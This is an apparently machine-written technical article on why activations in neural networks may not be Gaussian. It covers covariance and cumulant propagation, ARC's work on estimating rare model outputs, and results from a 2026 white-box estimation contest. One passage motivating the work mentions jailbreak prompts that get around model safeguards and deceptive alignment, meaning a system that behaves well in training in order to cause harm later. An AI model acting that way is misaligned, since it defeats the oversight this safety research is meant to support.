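# Outlier features and heavy-tailed activations: where central-limit reasoning fails in transformers

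## Why would anyone expect activations inside a neural network to be Gaussian?

An activation is a number that a neural network computes while turning an input into an output. To compute most activations, the network first multiplies each of several hundred or several thousand numbers by a weight and adds the products. By the central limit theorem, a sum of many small independent random quantities has a distribution close to a Gaussian, or bell curve, so it is natural to expect Gaussian activations throughout a network.

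The expectation matters in practice because a Gaussian is easy to calculate with. Its mean and covariance (the table of how each pair of quantities varies together) determine it completely, and several methods for predicting a network's behaviour from its weights rely on this.

### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer first cuts its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers for each one, the token's vector. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, worked with small transformers whose vectors have 512 coordinates; large models use several thousand. The model keeps one such vector per token and updates it from block to block. This running vector is the residual stream. If $h$ is the vector and $F$ is a block, the update is

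$$h \leftarrow h + F(\mathrm{norm}(h)).$$

Blocks only ever add to the stream, so a large value from an early block stays there until some later block adds its opposite.

Two kinds of block alternate. An attention block moves information between tokens. For each token it computes a set of non-negative weights, summing to one, over that token and the tokens before it, and uses them to average vectors derived from those tokens. A feed-forward block handles each token separately. It multiplies the incoming vector $x$ by a matrix of weights $W$, which gives one weighted sum for each of the block's neurons:

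$$z_i = \sum_j W_{ij}\, x_j .$$

It then applies a nonlinear function to each sum (ReLU, for instance, replaces negative numbers with zero) and multiplies the results by a second matrix to return to the width of the stream. The sum $z_i$ is called the neuron's pre-activation, and the central limit argument applies most directly to it. Many recent models use a gated variant, which computes two such sums per neuron and multiplies one by a nonlinear function of the other.

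The "norm" in the update is a rescaling step. In its most common current form, RMSNorm, the model divides each coordinate by the root mean square of all $d$ coordinates, then multiplies it by a constant $g_j$ that training has set:

$$x_j = g_j\, \frac{h_j}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{d}\sum_k h_k^2}} .$$

Apart from the constants, every vector therefore has the same length when it enters a block. A vector's coordinates are all divided by the same number, so a single very large coordinate shrinks the rest.

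### What the central limit theorem requires

The textbook version of the theorem covers independent draws from one distribution with finite variance. A neuron's terms $W_{ij}x_j$ differ in scale, so it needs the version for unequal terms, which Breheny (2024), in *Lindeberg-Feller central limit theorem*, sets out. Take independent terms $X_1, \dots, X_n$ with mean zero, and let $s_n^2$ be the variance of their sum. The sum divided by $s_n$ approaches a standard Gaussian if, for every $\varepsilon > 0$,

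$$\frac{1}{s_n^2}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \mathbb{E}\!\left[X_j^2\,\mathbf{1}\big(|X_j| \ge \varepsilon s_n\big)\right] \to 0 \quad \text{as } n \to \infty .$$

The Lindeberg condition requires that values of a single term comparable in size to the standard deviation of the whole sum contribute a share of the variance that goes to zero as the number of terms grows.

It follows that no single term can keep a fixed share of the variance as the number of terms grows. Zhou (2022) proves this in lecture notes by splitting one term's variance into the part from values below $\varepsilon s_n$ and the part from values above. The lower part is at most $\varepsilon^2 s_n^2$, the Lindeberg condition makes the upper part negligible, and $\varepsilon$ can be arbitrarily small.

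The converse does not hold, which matters for neural networks. In an example from Zhou, the $k$-th term equals $\pm 1$ with total probability $1-c$, equals $\pm k$ with total probability $c/k^2$, and is otherwise zero, for some $c$ between 0 and 1. Every term has variance 1, so no term dominates, but the condition still fails because rare huge values account for a share $c$ of the variance. These values are so rare that only finitely many occur, so the rescaled sum converges to a Gaussian with variance $1-c$. Someone who assumed a Gaussian with the correct variance of 1 would overstate the ordinary spread and understate the extremes.

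Full independence is a separate requirement, and it is stronger than independence between every pair of terms. Zhou also describes a way to build many $\pm 1$ terms from a few coin flips so that every pair is independent. Eleven flips give 1,024 terms, whose sum has variance 1,024, as it would with full independence. A Gaussian model therefore predicts a sum with a typical size of about 32, but the sum is zero with probability 1,023/1,024 and $\pm 1{,}024$ otherwise. The activations in one layer all depend on the same input, just as these terms all depend on the same coins, so checking that pairs of activations are uncorrelated does not establish the full independence the theorem needs.

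How quickly a weighted sum approaches a Gaussian depends on how evenly the weights spread the variance and how often individual terms take extreme values. A distribution is heavy-tailed if it gives extreme values more probability than a Gaussian of the same variance. Breheny simulated the estimation of a regression coefficient, whose error is a weighted sum of noise terms, using 100 observations and 1,000 repetitions. Heavy-tailed noise alone left the estimates close to Gaussian, and so did two observations with outsized weight when the noise was nearly Gaussian. With both together, the most extreme estimates were about ten standard deviations from the center, compared with about three for 1,000 Gaussian draws. Raising the number of observations to 1,000 reduced the extremes to about four. A neuron's weighted sum is fairly similar. A few large weights or a few heavy-tailed inputs may do little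 harm to the Gaussian approximation, unless the large weights fall on the heavy-tailed inputs.

### Cumulants and excess kurtosis

Statisticians often measure departures from a Gaussian with cumulants, a series of numbers that describe a distribution. The first cumulant is the mean and the second is the variance. All later ones are zero for a Gaussian, and no other distribution has that property. Groups of variables have joint cumulants, of which the covariance is the simplest. For a variable $X$ with mean zero, the fourth cumulant is

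$$\kappa_4 = \mathbb{E}[X^4] - 3\,\big(\mathbb{E}[X^2]\big)^2 ,$$

and the excess kurtosis is $\kappa_4$ divided by the squared variance. The division makes it independent of the units.

An activation that is 0 on 98% of inputs, $+10$ on 1% and $-10$ on 1% has variance $0.02 \times 100 = 2$ and an average fourth power of $0.02 \times 10{,}000 = 200$. Its fourth cumulant is $200 - 3 \times 4 = 188$, so its excess kurtosis is $188/4 = 47$. For comparison, a fair coin flip scored as $\pm 1$ has excess kurtosis $-2$, and the Laplace distribution, two exponential curves placed back to back, has 3. Excess kurtosis is a useful but incomplete summary, since a distribution can have zero excess kurtosis and still not be Gaussian.

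Cumulants of independent variables add, which gives a simple formula for how fast a sum approaches a Gaussian. If term $j$ supplies a share $p_j$ of the variance and has excess kurtosis $k_j$, then

$$\text{excess kurtosis of the sum} = \sum_j p_j^2\, k_j .$$

The sum of 1,000 independent copies of the activation above, each contributing an equal share of the variance, has an excess kurtosis of $47/1{,}000 = 0.047$ and is hard to tell from a Gaussian. Scaling up one copy until it supplies half of the variance raises the excess kurtosis of the sum to about 11.8. The effective number of terms, which is one divided by the sum of the squared variance shares, falls from 1,000 to about 4, although the sum still has 1,000 terms.

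### Random weights or random inputs

A well-known body of theory does prove that wide networks are Gaussian, and it is easy to take it as settling the matter. The randomness in that theory lies in the weights. Lee, Bahri and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Neural Networks as Gaussian Processes*, consider a network before any training, with independent weights of mean zero and variance $\sigma_w^2/N$, where $N$ is the width of the layer. They hold the input fixed. Each pre-activation is then a sum of $N$ independent terms with the same distribution, and as $N$ grows it becomes Gaussian. For several fixed inputs at once, the pre-activations of a neuron become jointly Gaussian, which is the definition of a Gaussian process. One can compute the covariance between two inputs layer by layer:

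$$K^{l}(x,x') = \sigma_b^2 + \sigma_w^2\; \mathbb{E}\big[\phi(z)\,\phi(z')\big],$$

where $\phi$ is the nonlinear function, $\sigma_b^2$ is the variance of an added constant called the bias, and $z$ and $z'$ are Gaussian with the covariance of the layer before.

Radford Neal reached this result in the mid-1990s for networks with one hidden layer. Lee and colleagues extended it to deep networks by taking the layers to infinite width one after another, and *Gaussian Process Behaviour in Wide Deep Neural Networks* (Matthews, Rowland and colleagues, 2018) proved convergence when all the layers widen together. Real networks have finite width, but the result still holds approximately. *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (Dunbar and Aaronson, 2025) restates a theorem by Roberts, Yaida and Hanin in which the non-Gaussian corrections shrink roughly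 in proportion to one over the width.

All of these results describe what happens across many networks. Draw a thousand sets of random weights, feed each network the same sentence, and a given neuron's value will follow a bell curve. Anyone who wants to know how a particular model behaves faces the reverse situation: one network, with the weights that training gave it, and many different sentences. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, use terms from statistical physics for the two averages. The average over weights is "annealed", and the average over inputs with the weights held fixed is "quenched". (An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a plain network of fully connected layers, without attention.)

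The annealed result implies little about the quenched one, as a small example shows. Suppose an input has 100 in its first coordinate and zeros elsewhere. Over random Gaussian weights, the pre-activation is 100 times a Gaussian weight, so it is exactly Gaussian at any width. Now suppose the weights are fixed and the first coordinate varies across inputs, usually near zero and occasionally at 100, while the other coordinates stay at zero. The pre-activation is then a constant times the first coordinate, so it has the same excess kurtosis as that coordinate. The Gaussian result over weights holds for any fixed input, so it gives no information about how heavy-tailed the inputs are.

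With the weights fixed, the central limit theorem for independent, identically distributed terms no longer applies. The terms $W_{ij}x_j$ have unequal variances because the weights differ, and they depend on one another because every $x_j$ comes from the same text. Both problems are fairly mild in a network with random weights. If the incoming coordinates have equal variance and the weights are Gaussian, the effective number of terms is about a third of the width, or more than 1,300 in a layer 4,096 wide. Wu and colleagues note that the covariance between two different neurons in such a network is typically no larger than the order of one over the square root of the width. Training then changes the weights to fit the data, and nothing in the procedure keeps the effective number of terms large or the covariances small.

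Some published histograms pool all the coordinates of a layer. If each coordinate is Gaussian over inputs but some have much larger variance than others, the pooled histogram will be heavy-tailed even though no single coordinate is. A claim that activations are or are not Gaussian is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what varied and what stayed fixed.

### The presumption of independence

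A second route to Gaussian models does not require verifying the theorem's conditions first. In *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) start with how to estimate a quantity that is too hard to calculate exactly. They work at the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that does theoretical research on AI alignment. By default, they treat two quantities as independent, and so estimate $\mathbb{E}[XY]$ as $\mathbb{E}[X]\,\mathbb{E}[Y]$, until someone finds a reason not to. They say mathematicians already reason this way, and credit Terence Tao with stating the approach explicitly.

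Their main example is the twin primes, pairs of primes that differ by two. A random number below $N$ is prime with probability about $1/\ln N$, so if "$x$ is prime" and "$x+2$ is prime" were independent, there would be about $N/\ln^2 N$ pairs below $N$. Dependence between the two events changes this estimate. If $x$ is odd, $x+2$ is also odd and therefore more likely to be prime. Together, all the known corrections raise the estimate by about 30%. A correction can also overturn an estimate completely. The same reasoning predicts infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by one, but one number in each pair must be even, so the only such pair is 2 and 3.

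The presumption of independence leads to a Gaussian model of a layer's activations. Suppose we know the means and covariances of three activations and need the average of their product, which also depends on their unknown third-order joint cumulant. Christiano and colleagues propose setting any unknown joint cumulant to zero, which generalises treating two variables as independent. If only means and covariances are known, this sets every higher cumulant to zero, and the distribution with those cumulants is Gaussian. They also argue that the Gaussian has the highest entropy of all distributions with a given covariance, so it assumes the least extra information, and that if the true distribution isn't Gaussian, it is unclear whether the answer would be higher or lower. Covariance propagation, which models each layer's activations as one multivariate Gaussian, relies on this reasoning, as does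 its extension to higher cumulants, cumulant propagation.

Christiano and colleagues say they do not regard zero as the "right" guess for an unknown cumulant, only as better than nothing. In one of their examples, a small logic circuit, treating all the parts as independent gives a probability of 30/64 for an output of 1. The true probability is 16/64, because two of the parts share an input. The entropy argument also does not apply once a variable's fourth cumulant is known to be well above zero, because no distribution then has the highest entropy. A variable that is almost always Gaussian, but with tiny probability takes a single enormous value, can have entropy as close as one likes to that of a Gaussian.

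The argument about direction looks even weaker for trained language models. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024), a later paper in the same line of work, proposes that a good estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. If activations turn out to be heavy-tailed in model after model, a Gaussian estimate will consistently give too little probability to extreme values. That error is predictable, so it is a reason to revise the default under the presumption's own rules.

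### Why estimate at all, when one can sample?

People usually estimate how often a model does something by running it many times and counting. This fails for events that are very rare and very harmful. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* gives the example of an AI engineering assistant that must never suggest an action leading to large-scale harm. Given a model $M$, a detector $C$ that outputs 1 for catastrophic suggestions, and inputs $x$ from some distribution, we want the probability that $C(M(x)) = 1$. Billions of samples might not contain a single case. Wu and Hilton call the general task low probability estimation, and note that when the true probability is far below $1/n$, the count from $n$ samples is almost always zero, so it cannot distinguish $10^{-10}$ from $10^{-20}$.

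Such small probabilities matter partly because an input that is rare in testing can become common in use, especially if people search for it, as they do when they write "jailbreak" prompts to get around a model's safeguards. The standard remedy, adversarial training, involves searching for bad inputs and training the model on them, so it cannot correct a failure that nobody finds. The Alignment Research Center is also concerned with deceptive alignment, in which a system behaves well during training so that it can cause harm later. Such a system might reveal itself only very rarely, but the Center argues that a rough estimate of how likely it is to act catastrophically could still expose it, because a system that sometimes chooses catastrophic actions should take them far more often than one that could take them only by accident.

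The alternative is to deduce a mechanistic estimate from the network's weights, without running the network on sampled inputs. In a simple example from the Alignment Research Center, the detector fires only when an output is too large in 20 separate directions at once, and each of these events happens on one input in 100. If the 20 events are independent, the probability that the detector fires is $(1/100)^{20} = 10^{-40}$, which is far too small to estimate by sampling. This result depends heavily on the independence assumption, because if the 20 events always happened together, the probability would be one in 100.

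The simplest version of the Center's approach carries a Gaussian model forward layer by layer to the output, so the shape of the tails matters a great deal. A Gaussian variable exceeds its mean by six standard deviations about once in a billion draws, while a Laplace variable with the same mean and variance does so about once in 10,000. The difference between the two distributions might be tolerable when estimating an average over ordinary inputs, but it changes the estimated probability of a catastrophe this far into the tail by a factor of 100,000. Even when its conditions hold, the central limit theorem is of limited help here, because it describes how the distribution as a whole converges and does not bound the relative error of a tiny tail probability.

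Whether we should expect Gaussian activations in a particular model therefore depends on its weights and inputs. Each sum needs many nearly independent terms that contribute comparable shares of the variance, with few rare, enormous values among them. Random weights tend to meet these conditions. Trained language models may not, since many contain massive activations, which are single values hundreds or thousands of times the typical size. Do trained transformers meet the conditions of the central limit theorem, and if not, how inaccurate are the Gaussian estimates?

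## How well do Gaussian-based estimates work when the weights are random?

When the weights are random, Gaussian-based estimates beat sampling in wide networks with only a few layers. Wu and colleagues proved a version of this in May 2026, and in some of their experiments a refined Gaussian method matched the accuracy of sampling with less than a hundredth of the computation. The advantage shrinks as networks get deeper, and it can disappear even before training.

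The problem is about as favourable to Gaussian reasoning as a neural network problem can be. The network is an MLP with $L$ hidden layers, each $n$ neurons wide, and its weights are independent Gaussians with mean zero and variance $2/n$. The task is to estimate the average output of one such network over standard Gaussian inputs, given its weights.

### Covariance propagation, one layer at a time

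Covariance propagation carries two things through the network: a vector of means $\mu$ and a covariance matrix $\Sigma$. Each layer takes two steps.

The first step is the multiplication by the weight matrix $W$. If the incoming activations have mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, the pre-activations have

$$\mu_z = W\mu, \qquad \Sigma_z = W\,\Sigma\,W^{\top}.$$

These formulas are exact whatever the shape of the distribution.

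The second step is the ReLU, where the Gaussian assumption comes in. Treat a pre-activation $Z$ as Gaussian with mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$. Then

$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{ReLU}(Z)] = m\,\Phi(m/s) + s\,\varphi(m/s),$$

$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{ReLU}(Z)^2] = (m^2+s^2)\,\Phi(m/s) + m s\,\varphi(m/s),$$

where $\varphi$ is the density of a standard Gaussian and $\Phi$ is the probability that it falls below a given value. Subtracting the square of the first result from the second gives the new variance. For two different neurons, the method multiplies the old covariance by $\Phi(m_i/s_i)\,\Phi(m_j/s_j)$, the product of the probabilities that each neuron is active.

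Suppose a layer has two independent inputs, $x_1$ with mean 1 and $x_2$ with mean 0, both with variance 1. Let the two pre-activations be

$$z_1 = 0.6\,x_1 + 0.8\,x_2, \qquad z_2 = -0.6\,x_1 + 0.8\,x_2 .$$

The means of $z_1$ and $z_2$ are 0.6 and $-0.6$, both variances are $0.36 + 0.64 = 1$, and their covariance is $-0.36 + 0.64 = 0.28$. Since $\Phi(0.6) = 0.726$ and $\varphi(0.6) = 0.333$, the first neuron's average output is $0.6 \times 0.726 + 0.333 = 0.769$, and the second's is $-0.6 \times 0.274 + 0.333 = 0.169$. These differ by 0.6, as the true averages must, because $z_1$ and $-z_2$ have the same distribution. The variances fall to 0.596 and 0.145, and the covariance falls to $0.28 \times 0.726 \times 0.274 = 0.056$. The next layer's first step uses these numbers.

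Covariance propagation treats the weighted sums entering each layer as Gaussian. In the first hidden layer this is exactly true, because sums of Gaussian inputs are Gaussian, so the estimated means are exact there. Errors start in the second hidden layer, where the sums are over ReLU outputs. These outputs are far from Gaussian (the second neuron above outputs exactly zero on 73% of inputs), but each sum has hundreds of comparable terms, so by the central limit theorem it is still close to Gaussian. Wu and colleagues trace the basic mean and variance formulas back at least to work by Frey and Hinton in 1999.

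### Tracking higher cumulants

Cumulant propagation, which Christiano and colleagues introduced in 2022, carries forward all joint cumulants up to a chosen order $K$. With $K=1$, it tracks only the means. $K=2$ adds the covariances, and $K=3$ adds the third-order cumulants, which measure the skewness of single neurons and its analogues among groups of two or three neurons.

Matrix multiplication is again exact. The third-order cumulant of three pre-activations, for example, is a weighted sum of the incoming ones:

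$$\kappa(z_i,z_j,z_k) = \sum_{a,b,c} W_{ia}W_{jb}W_{kc}\;\kappa(x_a,x_b,x_c).$$

The nonlinear function is harder. Wu and colleagues write it as a Hermite expansion, a sum of the polynomials $1$, $x$, $x^2-1$, $x^3-3x$ and so on, which are uncorrelated with one another when $x$ is a standard Gaussian. The coefficient of order $k$ is the average of the function's $k$-th derivative over the Gaussian that matches the neuron's mean and variance. For a ReLU, the coefficient of order zero is the mean formula above, the first is $\Phi(m/s)$ and the second is $\varphi(m/s)/s$. A general formula then expresses every cumulant of the outputs as a sum of products of these coefficients and the cumulants of the inputs. If the pre-activations are jointly Gaussian, the formula for a covariance reduces to

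$$\mathrm{Cov}[f(Z_i), f(Z_j)] = \sum_{k=1}^{\infty} \frac{1}{k!}\; a_k^{(i)} a_k^{(j)}\; \mathrm{Cov}[Z_i,Z_j]^k ,$$

where $f$ is the nonlinear function and $a_k^{(i)}$ is neuron $i$'s coefficient of order $k$.

Any practical algorithm has to truncate this series. The worked example kept only the first term, 0.056, and the second would have added about 0.004. In a wide random network the error is smaller still, because covariances between different neurons shrink with width. At width 256, a typical covariance is around 1/16, and its square is around 1/256.

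That argument fails when the same neuron appears twice. A variance is the covariance of a neuron with itself, and neither it nor its powers shrink as the network widens. For the second neuron in the example, the first term alone would give a variance of $0.274^2 = 0.075$, about half the correct value of 0.145, and widening the network wouldn't reduce the error. Third- and higher-order cumulants that include a neuron more than once have the same problem.

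Wu and colleagues deal with this by expanding powers of the nonlinear function as well as the function itself. For a variance, the algorithm computes $\mathbb{E}[f(Z)^2]$ directly, as in the second ReLU formula, rather than from a truncated series. When $K$ is odd, they also add one number, the sum of all cumulants of order $K+1$ whose indices match up in pairs. For $K=1$ that is the total variance of the layer, so the simplest version of the method tracks $n$ means and one shared variance. The paired terms are worth tracking because each enters the next layer multiplied by squared weights, which are never negative, so their contributions add up while the others mostly cancel.

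When Wu and colleagues removed both adjustments, the error stopped shrinking with width, and the method was no longer competitive with sampling. The covariances between different neurons were as small as the theory requires, so someone who checked only those could easily have missed the problem.

### The comparison with sampling

With the adjustments in place, the mean squared error falls in proportion to $1/n^K$. Sampling $N$ inputs gives a mean squared error of $1/N$ relative to the output's variance, so covariance propagation ($K=2$) is about as accurate as $n^2$ samples, up to a constant. Most of its computation is multiplying $n \times n$ matrices, which takes about as much arithmetic as running the network on $n$ inputs, so it needs less arithmetic than sampling by a factor of order $n$ for the same accuracy.

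Storing every third-order cumulant separately would take nearly 17 million numbers per layer in a network of width 256. Wu and colleagues found that for width $n$ and $K \ge 3$, the table of cumulants of order $K$ has a compact form with about $n^{K-1}$ numbers instead of $n^K$, and that each step of the algorithm preserves this form. The resulting algorithm, which they call factorized, reaches a mean squared error of order $\varepsilon^2$ in time of order $n/\varepsilon^2$, compared with $n^2/\varepsilon^2$ for sampling.

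The proof requires the depth to stay fixed while the width $n$ grows. The error target $\varepsilon^2$ must be of order $1/n^2$ or smaller, but it must shrink no faster than some fixed power of $1/n$. For looser targets, the proof guarantees only that the basic algorithm matches sampling. The proof also covers only polynomial activation functions, which excludes ReLU, although Wu and colleagues believe that more work would extend it. The accuracy is an average over random draws of the weights, and the theorem gives no guarantee at any particular width.

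Wu and colleagues tested ReLU networks up to 256 neurons wide and between 2 and 12 hidden layers deep, with $K$ from 1 to 4 and five random seeds. They used about 17 billion samples per network to establish the true averages. At width 256 with two hidden layers, the factorized algorithms outperformed sampling by a factor of around 1,000. With four hidden layers, the factor was between 10 and 100. With eight, the algorithms began to do worse than sampling once $K$ reached 4. The algorithms did poorly on narrow networks at most depths, and raising $K$ there could make the estimate worse. Networks using GELU or tanh instead of ReLU gave similar results.

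The comparison counts arithmetic operations. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, the Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) summary of the research, adds that the algorithms often run slower than sampling because ARC made no serious attempt to optimize them for hardware.

The rare-event test is probably the most interesting for safety. Wu and colleagues replaced the last nonlinear function of a four-layer network with a threshold that outputs 1 if the pre-activation exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise, so the average output is a probability. They ran the factorized algorithm with $K=3$, using about as much compute as 5,695 samples. Its typical error was still under 30% for probabilities a hundred times smaller than one in 5,695, or roughly two in a million, and it continued to beat every alternative they tried until the probabilities were nearly 10,000 times smaller than one in 5,695. This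 is good evidence that the approach can estimate tail probabilities too small for sampling to be useful, but it comes from a shallow random network, whose pre-activations already have close to Gaussian tails.

Wu and colleagues also used their estimates to train a small network to imitate a random one. This worked but was slightly less efficient than ordinary training. They suggest this may be because their guarantees cover only random weights. ARC expects specific higher-order deviations from a Gaussian to matter much more in trained networks.

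### Depth matters relative to width

Wu and colleagues conjecture that the error is at most a constant times $(L/n)^K$, where the constant depends on $K$. A heuristic argument supports this, and their measurements at width 256 roughly follow $L^K$ in the deeper networks. At that rate, going from 4 to 32 hidden layers at a fixed width would multiply the error by 64 for $K=2$ and by 512 for $K=3$. Sampling error, in the same units, doesn't grow with depth.

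Using higher orders is a poor solution. From third order on, each increase in $K$ multiplies the running time by about $n$ and, if the conjecture holds, divides the error by about $n/L$, while spending the same extra time on samples divides the error by $n$. Cumulant propagation therefore loses some of its initial advantage over sampling at each order, which is consistent with its poor result at eight hidden layers and $K=4$.

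A short calculation helps to explain why the ratio of depth to width matters. Fix one input and let the weights be random. Given the activations in one layer, the pre-activations in the next are exactly Gaussian, and they all have the same variance,

$$V = \frac{2}{n}\sum_j \mathrm{ReLU}(z_j)^2 .$$

But $V$ is an average over finitely many neurons, so it fluctuates from one draw of the weights to the next. Its variance, relative to its squared mean, is $5/n$ after one hidden layer. These fluctuations multiply from layer to layer, and a Gaussian whose variance $V$ is itself random is no longer Gaussian. Its excess kurtosis is

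$$\frac{3\,\mathrm{Var}(V)}{(\mathbb{E}V)^2} = 3\left[\left(1+\frac{5}{n}\right)^{L} - 1\right] \approx \frac{15L}{n},$$

where the approximation holds while $L/n$ is small. At width 256 this gives 0.24 after 4 hidden layers, 0.50 after 8 and 2.6 after 32. The last figure is close to that of a Laplace distribution. A network 1,024 wide and 16 deep has the same ratio of depth to width as one 256 wide and 4 deep, and its excess kurtosis is also 0.24.

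Exactly Gaussian pre-activations at finite width therefore require special conditions, which standard ReLU networks with Gaussian weights do not meet. In *Gaussian Pre-Activations in Neural Networks: Myth or Reality?*, Wolinski and Arbel (2025) derive constraints on the nonlinear function and the weight distribution, and construct matched pairs of the two that keep the pre-activations Gaussian at every depth, even in narrow networks.

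The calculation above averages over weights, so we cannot use it to determine how non-Gaussian a single network is over its inputs. Contestants in a 2026 competition measured this non-Gaussianity.

### The White-Box Estimation Challenge

ARC launched the White-Box Estimation Challenge with the competition platform AIcrowd because its own methods "break down as the depth grows" and it was confident that others could improve them. Contestants receive the weights of random ReLU networks and must estimate each neuron's average output in the final layer within a fixed compute budget. They may use any method, including sampling. Phase 1 used networks 256 neurons wide and 32 layers deep, with a budget large enough to run a network on about 65,000 inputs.

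At these dimensions, the Gaussian model has a consistent bias. The contestant pscamillo (2026) found in *Characterizing a systematic scale bias in Gaussian-closure activation estimation* that covariance propagation overestimates the final-layer averages. Multiplying its estimates by 0.992 cut the squared error to about a third, and the same factor worked on networks not used to choose it. The best factor is exactly 1 at the first layer and falls steadily in later layers, so the bias grows with depth.

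In the same report, the excess kurtosis of the pre-activations over inputs rises from 0 to an average of 0.40 by the last layer, and it is positive in 99% of neurons. This is far below the 2.6 calculated over random weights. Much of the difference probably arises because deep random ReLU networks give similar outputs for different inputs, so the fluctuations in scale affect the typical size of a network's activations more than their spread. Still, a random network with perfectly Gaussian inputs develops slightly heavy tails without any training.

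Heavy tails would produce a bias in the observed direction, but their effect at the last layer is too small to explain it. For a pre-activation centered at zero, an excess kurtosis of 0.40 makes the average ReLU output about 1.7% lower, to first order, than for a Gaussian of the same variance. But pscamillo reports that final-layer pre-activations typically lie about three standard deviations from zero, where the ReLU is almost a straight line and the shape of the distribution hardly affects the mean. So correcting for kurtosis at the last layer alone did almost nothing. No contestant had derived the factor of 0.992 from the equations by the end of Phase 1.

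How errors build up became clearer when contestants replaced parts of the calculation with the truth. Henry (2026), in *Stabilizing Cumulant Propagation at Depth 32*, used the true means and covariances, taken from very large samples, and obtained these errors:

| Calculation at width 256, depth 32 | Mean squared error, final layer |
|---|---|
| Gaussian model through all 32 layers | $6.0 \times 10^{-5}$ |
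| One Gaussian step at layer 32, starting from true means and covariances | $1.16 \times 10^{-6}$ |
| All 32 layers, with the means reset to the truth at each layer | $1.64 \times 10^{-6}$ |
| All 32 layers, with the covariances reset | $1.0 \times 10^{-4}$ |
| All 32 layers, with only the variances reset | $1.8 \times 10^{-4}$ |

A single Gaussian step is accurate even at layer 32, but chaining 32 steps makes the error 52 times larger. Surprisingly, supplying correct information makes the estimate worse in the last two rows. Henry explains that errors in the covariances partly cancel errors in the means, so removing only one set leaves the other uncancelled.

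Fixing such a method one piece at a time may therefore not improve the final estimate. Henry computed corrections to the means, variances and covariances from the true higher cumulants. Each correction made its own step far more accurate, but together they made the full chain less accurate. When Henry instead fitted the corrections layer by layer to the chain's accumulated errors, they reduced the final error by a factor of about eight.

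In *Sampling-Free Estimation of Deep ReLU Activations*, another contestant, Pepper (2026), supplied each neuron's true skewness and kurtosis at every layer, and the final error fell from about $10^{-4}$ to $2 \times 10^{-7}$. This appears to conflict with Henry's result, but the two experiments corrected different things. Pepper used the higher cumulants to correct only the means and left the covariances uncorrected, much as in Henry's third row, which also went well. I don't consider the matter settled, because pscamillo also tried a correction from exact skewness and kurtosis, and it made the estimated means worse. Still, both Henry and Pepper find that the difficulty is getting accurate moments deep in the network. With true means and covariances at every layer, Pepper's estimator would have beaten an efficient form of sampling by a factor of 4.7 using the same amount of computation.

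Those true values come from enormous samples, which an estimator cannot use. Pepper calculated that computing third-order cumulants exactly would have taken between 1.4 and 3.4 times the entire budget. It may not have helped much either. When pscamillo ran ARC's third-order code on 12 of the networks, its average error was higher than that from multiplying the covariance estimate by 0.992, which used about one five-hundredth of the compute.

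Whether the Gaussian model is less accurate than sampling at this size depends on how much computation is available. *A Technique Census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026) compares covariance propagation with plain sampling at equal compute across five widths and seven depths. At width 256 and depth 32, the two were level, with an error ratio of 1.04 (95% interval 0.75 to 1.38). The depth at which sampling overtakes covariance propagation rises from below 24 at width 64 to at least 48 at width 1,024. But covariance propagation uses less than 1% of the Phase 1 compute budget and has no efficient way to use the rest, while sampling can use all of it. With the full budget, plain sampling had an error of $6.47 \times 10^{-7}$, about 90 times lower than the Gaussian model's. *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation* (skye_nygaard, 2026) reduced this to $2.4 \times 10^{-7}$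 by choosing the input points systematically instead of at random.

The contest's scoring made the gap look somewhat different, because it rewarded methods for using less compute but gave no further credit below a tenth of the budget. By that measure, pscamillo's corrected estimator was about four times worse than plain sampling. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026) reports that the best methods in Phase 1 tended to be variations of sampling, so the second phase moved to networks 1,024 wide and 16 deep "to make cumulant-propagation-style methods more competitive". Those dimensions are well inside the region where, in jamesrahenry's comparison, even uncorrected covariance propagation beats plain sampling with equal compute.

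Some contestants found better ways to handle depth. jamesrahenry describes Team Puffi's estimator, which replaces the full table of fourth-order cumulants with a handful of patterns in how the covariances vary together. The estimator had about half the error of ordinary fourth-order propagation with around 1/200 of the computation, though still eight times the error of the systematic sampling method. Team Puffi also measured how error grows with depth and found exponents of 2.69 for $K=3$ and 4.13 for $K=4$, where the conjecture of Wu and colleagues predicts 3 and 4.

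### Attention is non-Gaussian at any width

The results so far concern fully connected layers, where more width brings the network closer to a Gaussian, but attention layers behave differently. An attention layer determines how much one token draws on another from a similarity score, the inner product of two vectors of length $n$ divided by $\sqrt{n}$. With random weights, this score is a sum of $n$ small random terms, and dividing by $\sqrt{n}$ keeps its spread the same at any width. The attention weights depend on these scores, so they remain random even in an infinitely wide layer.

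*Infinite-Width Limit of a Single Attention Layer* (2025), by Sakai, Karakida and Imaizumi, derives the distribution of the layer's output. The output is Gaussian for fixed similarity scores. Since the scores are random, the overall distribution is a mixture of Gaussians with different covariances, and such a mixture is not Gaussian.

Suppose a token attends to two tokens whose vectors have independent coordinates with mean zero and variance 1. If the layer weights them equally, each coordinate of the output has variance $\tfrac14 + \tfrac14 = \tfrac12$. If it puts all the weight on one, the variance is 1. If each case has probability one half, the variance has mean 3/4 and variance 1/16, and the formula from the last calculation gives an excess kurtosis of $3 \times \tfrac{1}{16} \big/ \tfrac{9}{16} = \tfrac13$.

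All coordinates of the output share the same scores, so they are all large together or small together, even though they are uncorrelated. As a result, a weighted sum of 4,096 of them has the same excess kurtosis of 1/3 as a single coordinate. The coin-flip sums in the previous section fail to be Gaussian for the same reason. Covariance propagation would predict a very nearly Gaussian sum, because the covariance between each pair of coordinates is zero.

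Real transformers reduce this effect by adding the outputs of many attention heads, each with its own scores. If 32 independent heads contributed equally, the excess kurtosis in the example would fall to about 0.01. Earlier theories obtained a Gaussian limit by letting the number of heads go to infinity. The reduction requires the heads' outputs to be independent and similar in size, which is true with random weights but may not be true after training.

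## How large are the outliers in trained language models, and do they vary?

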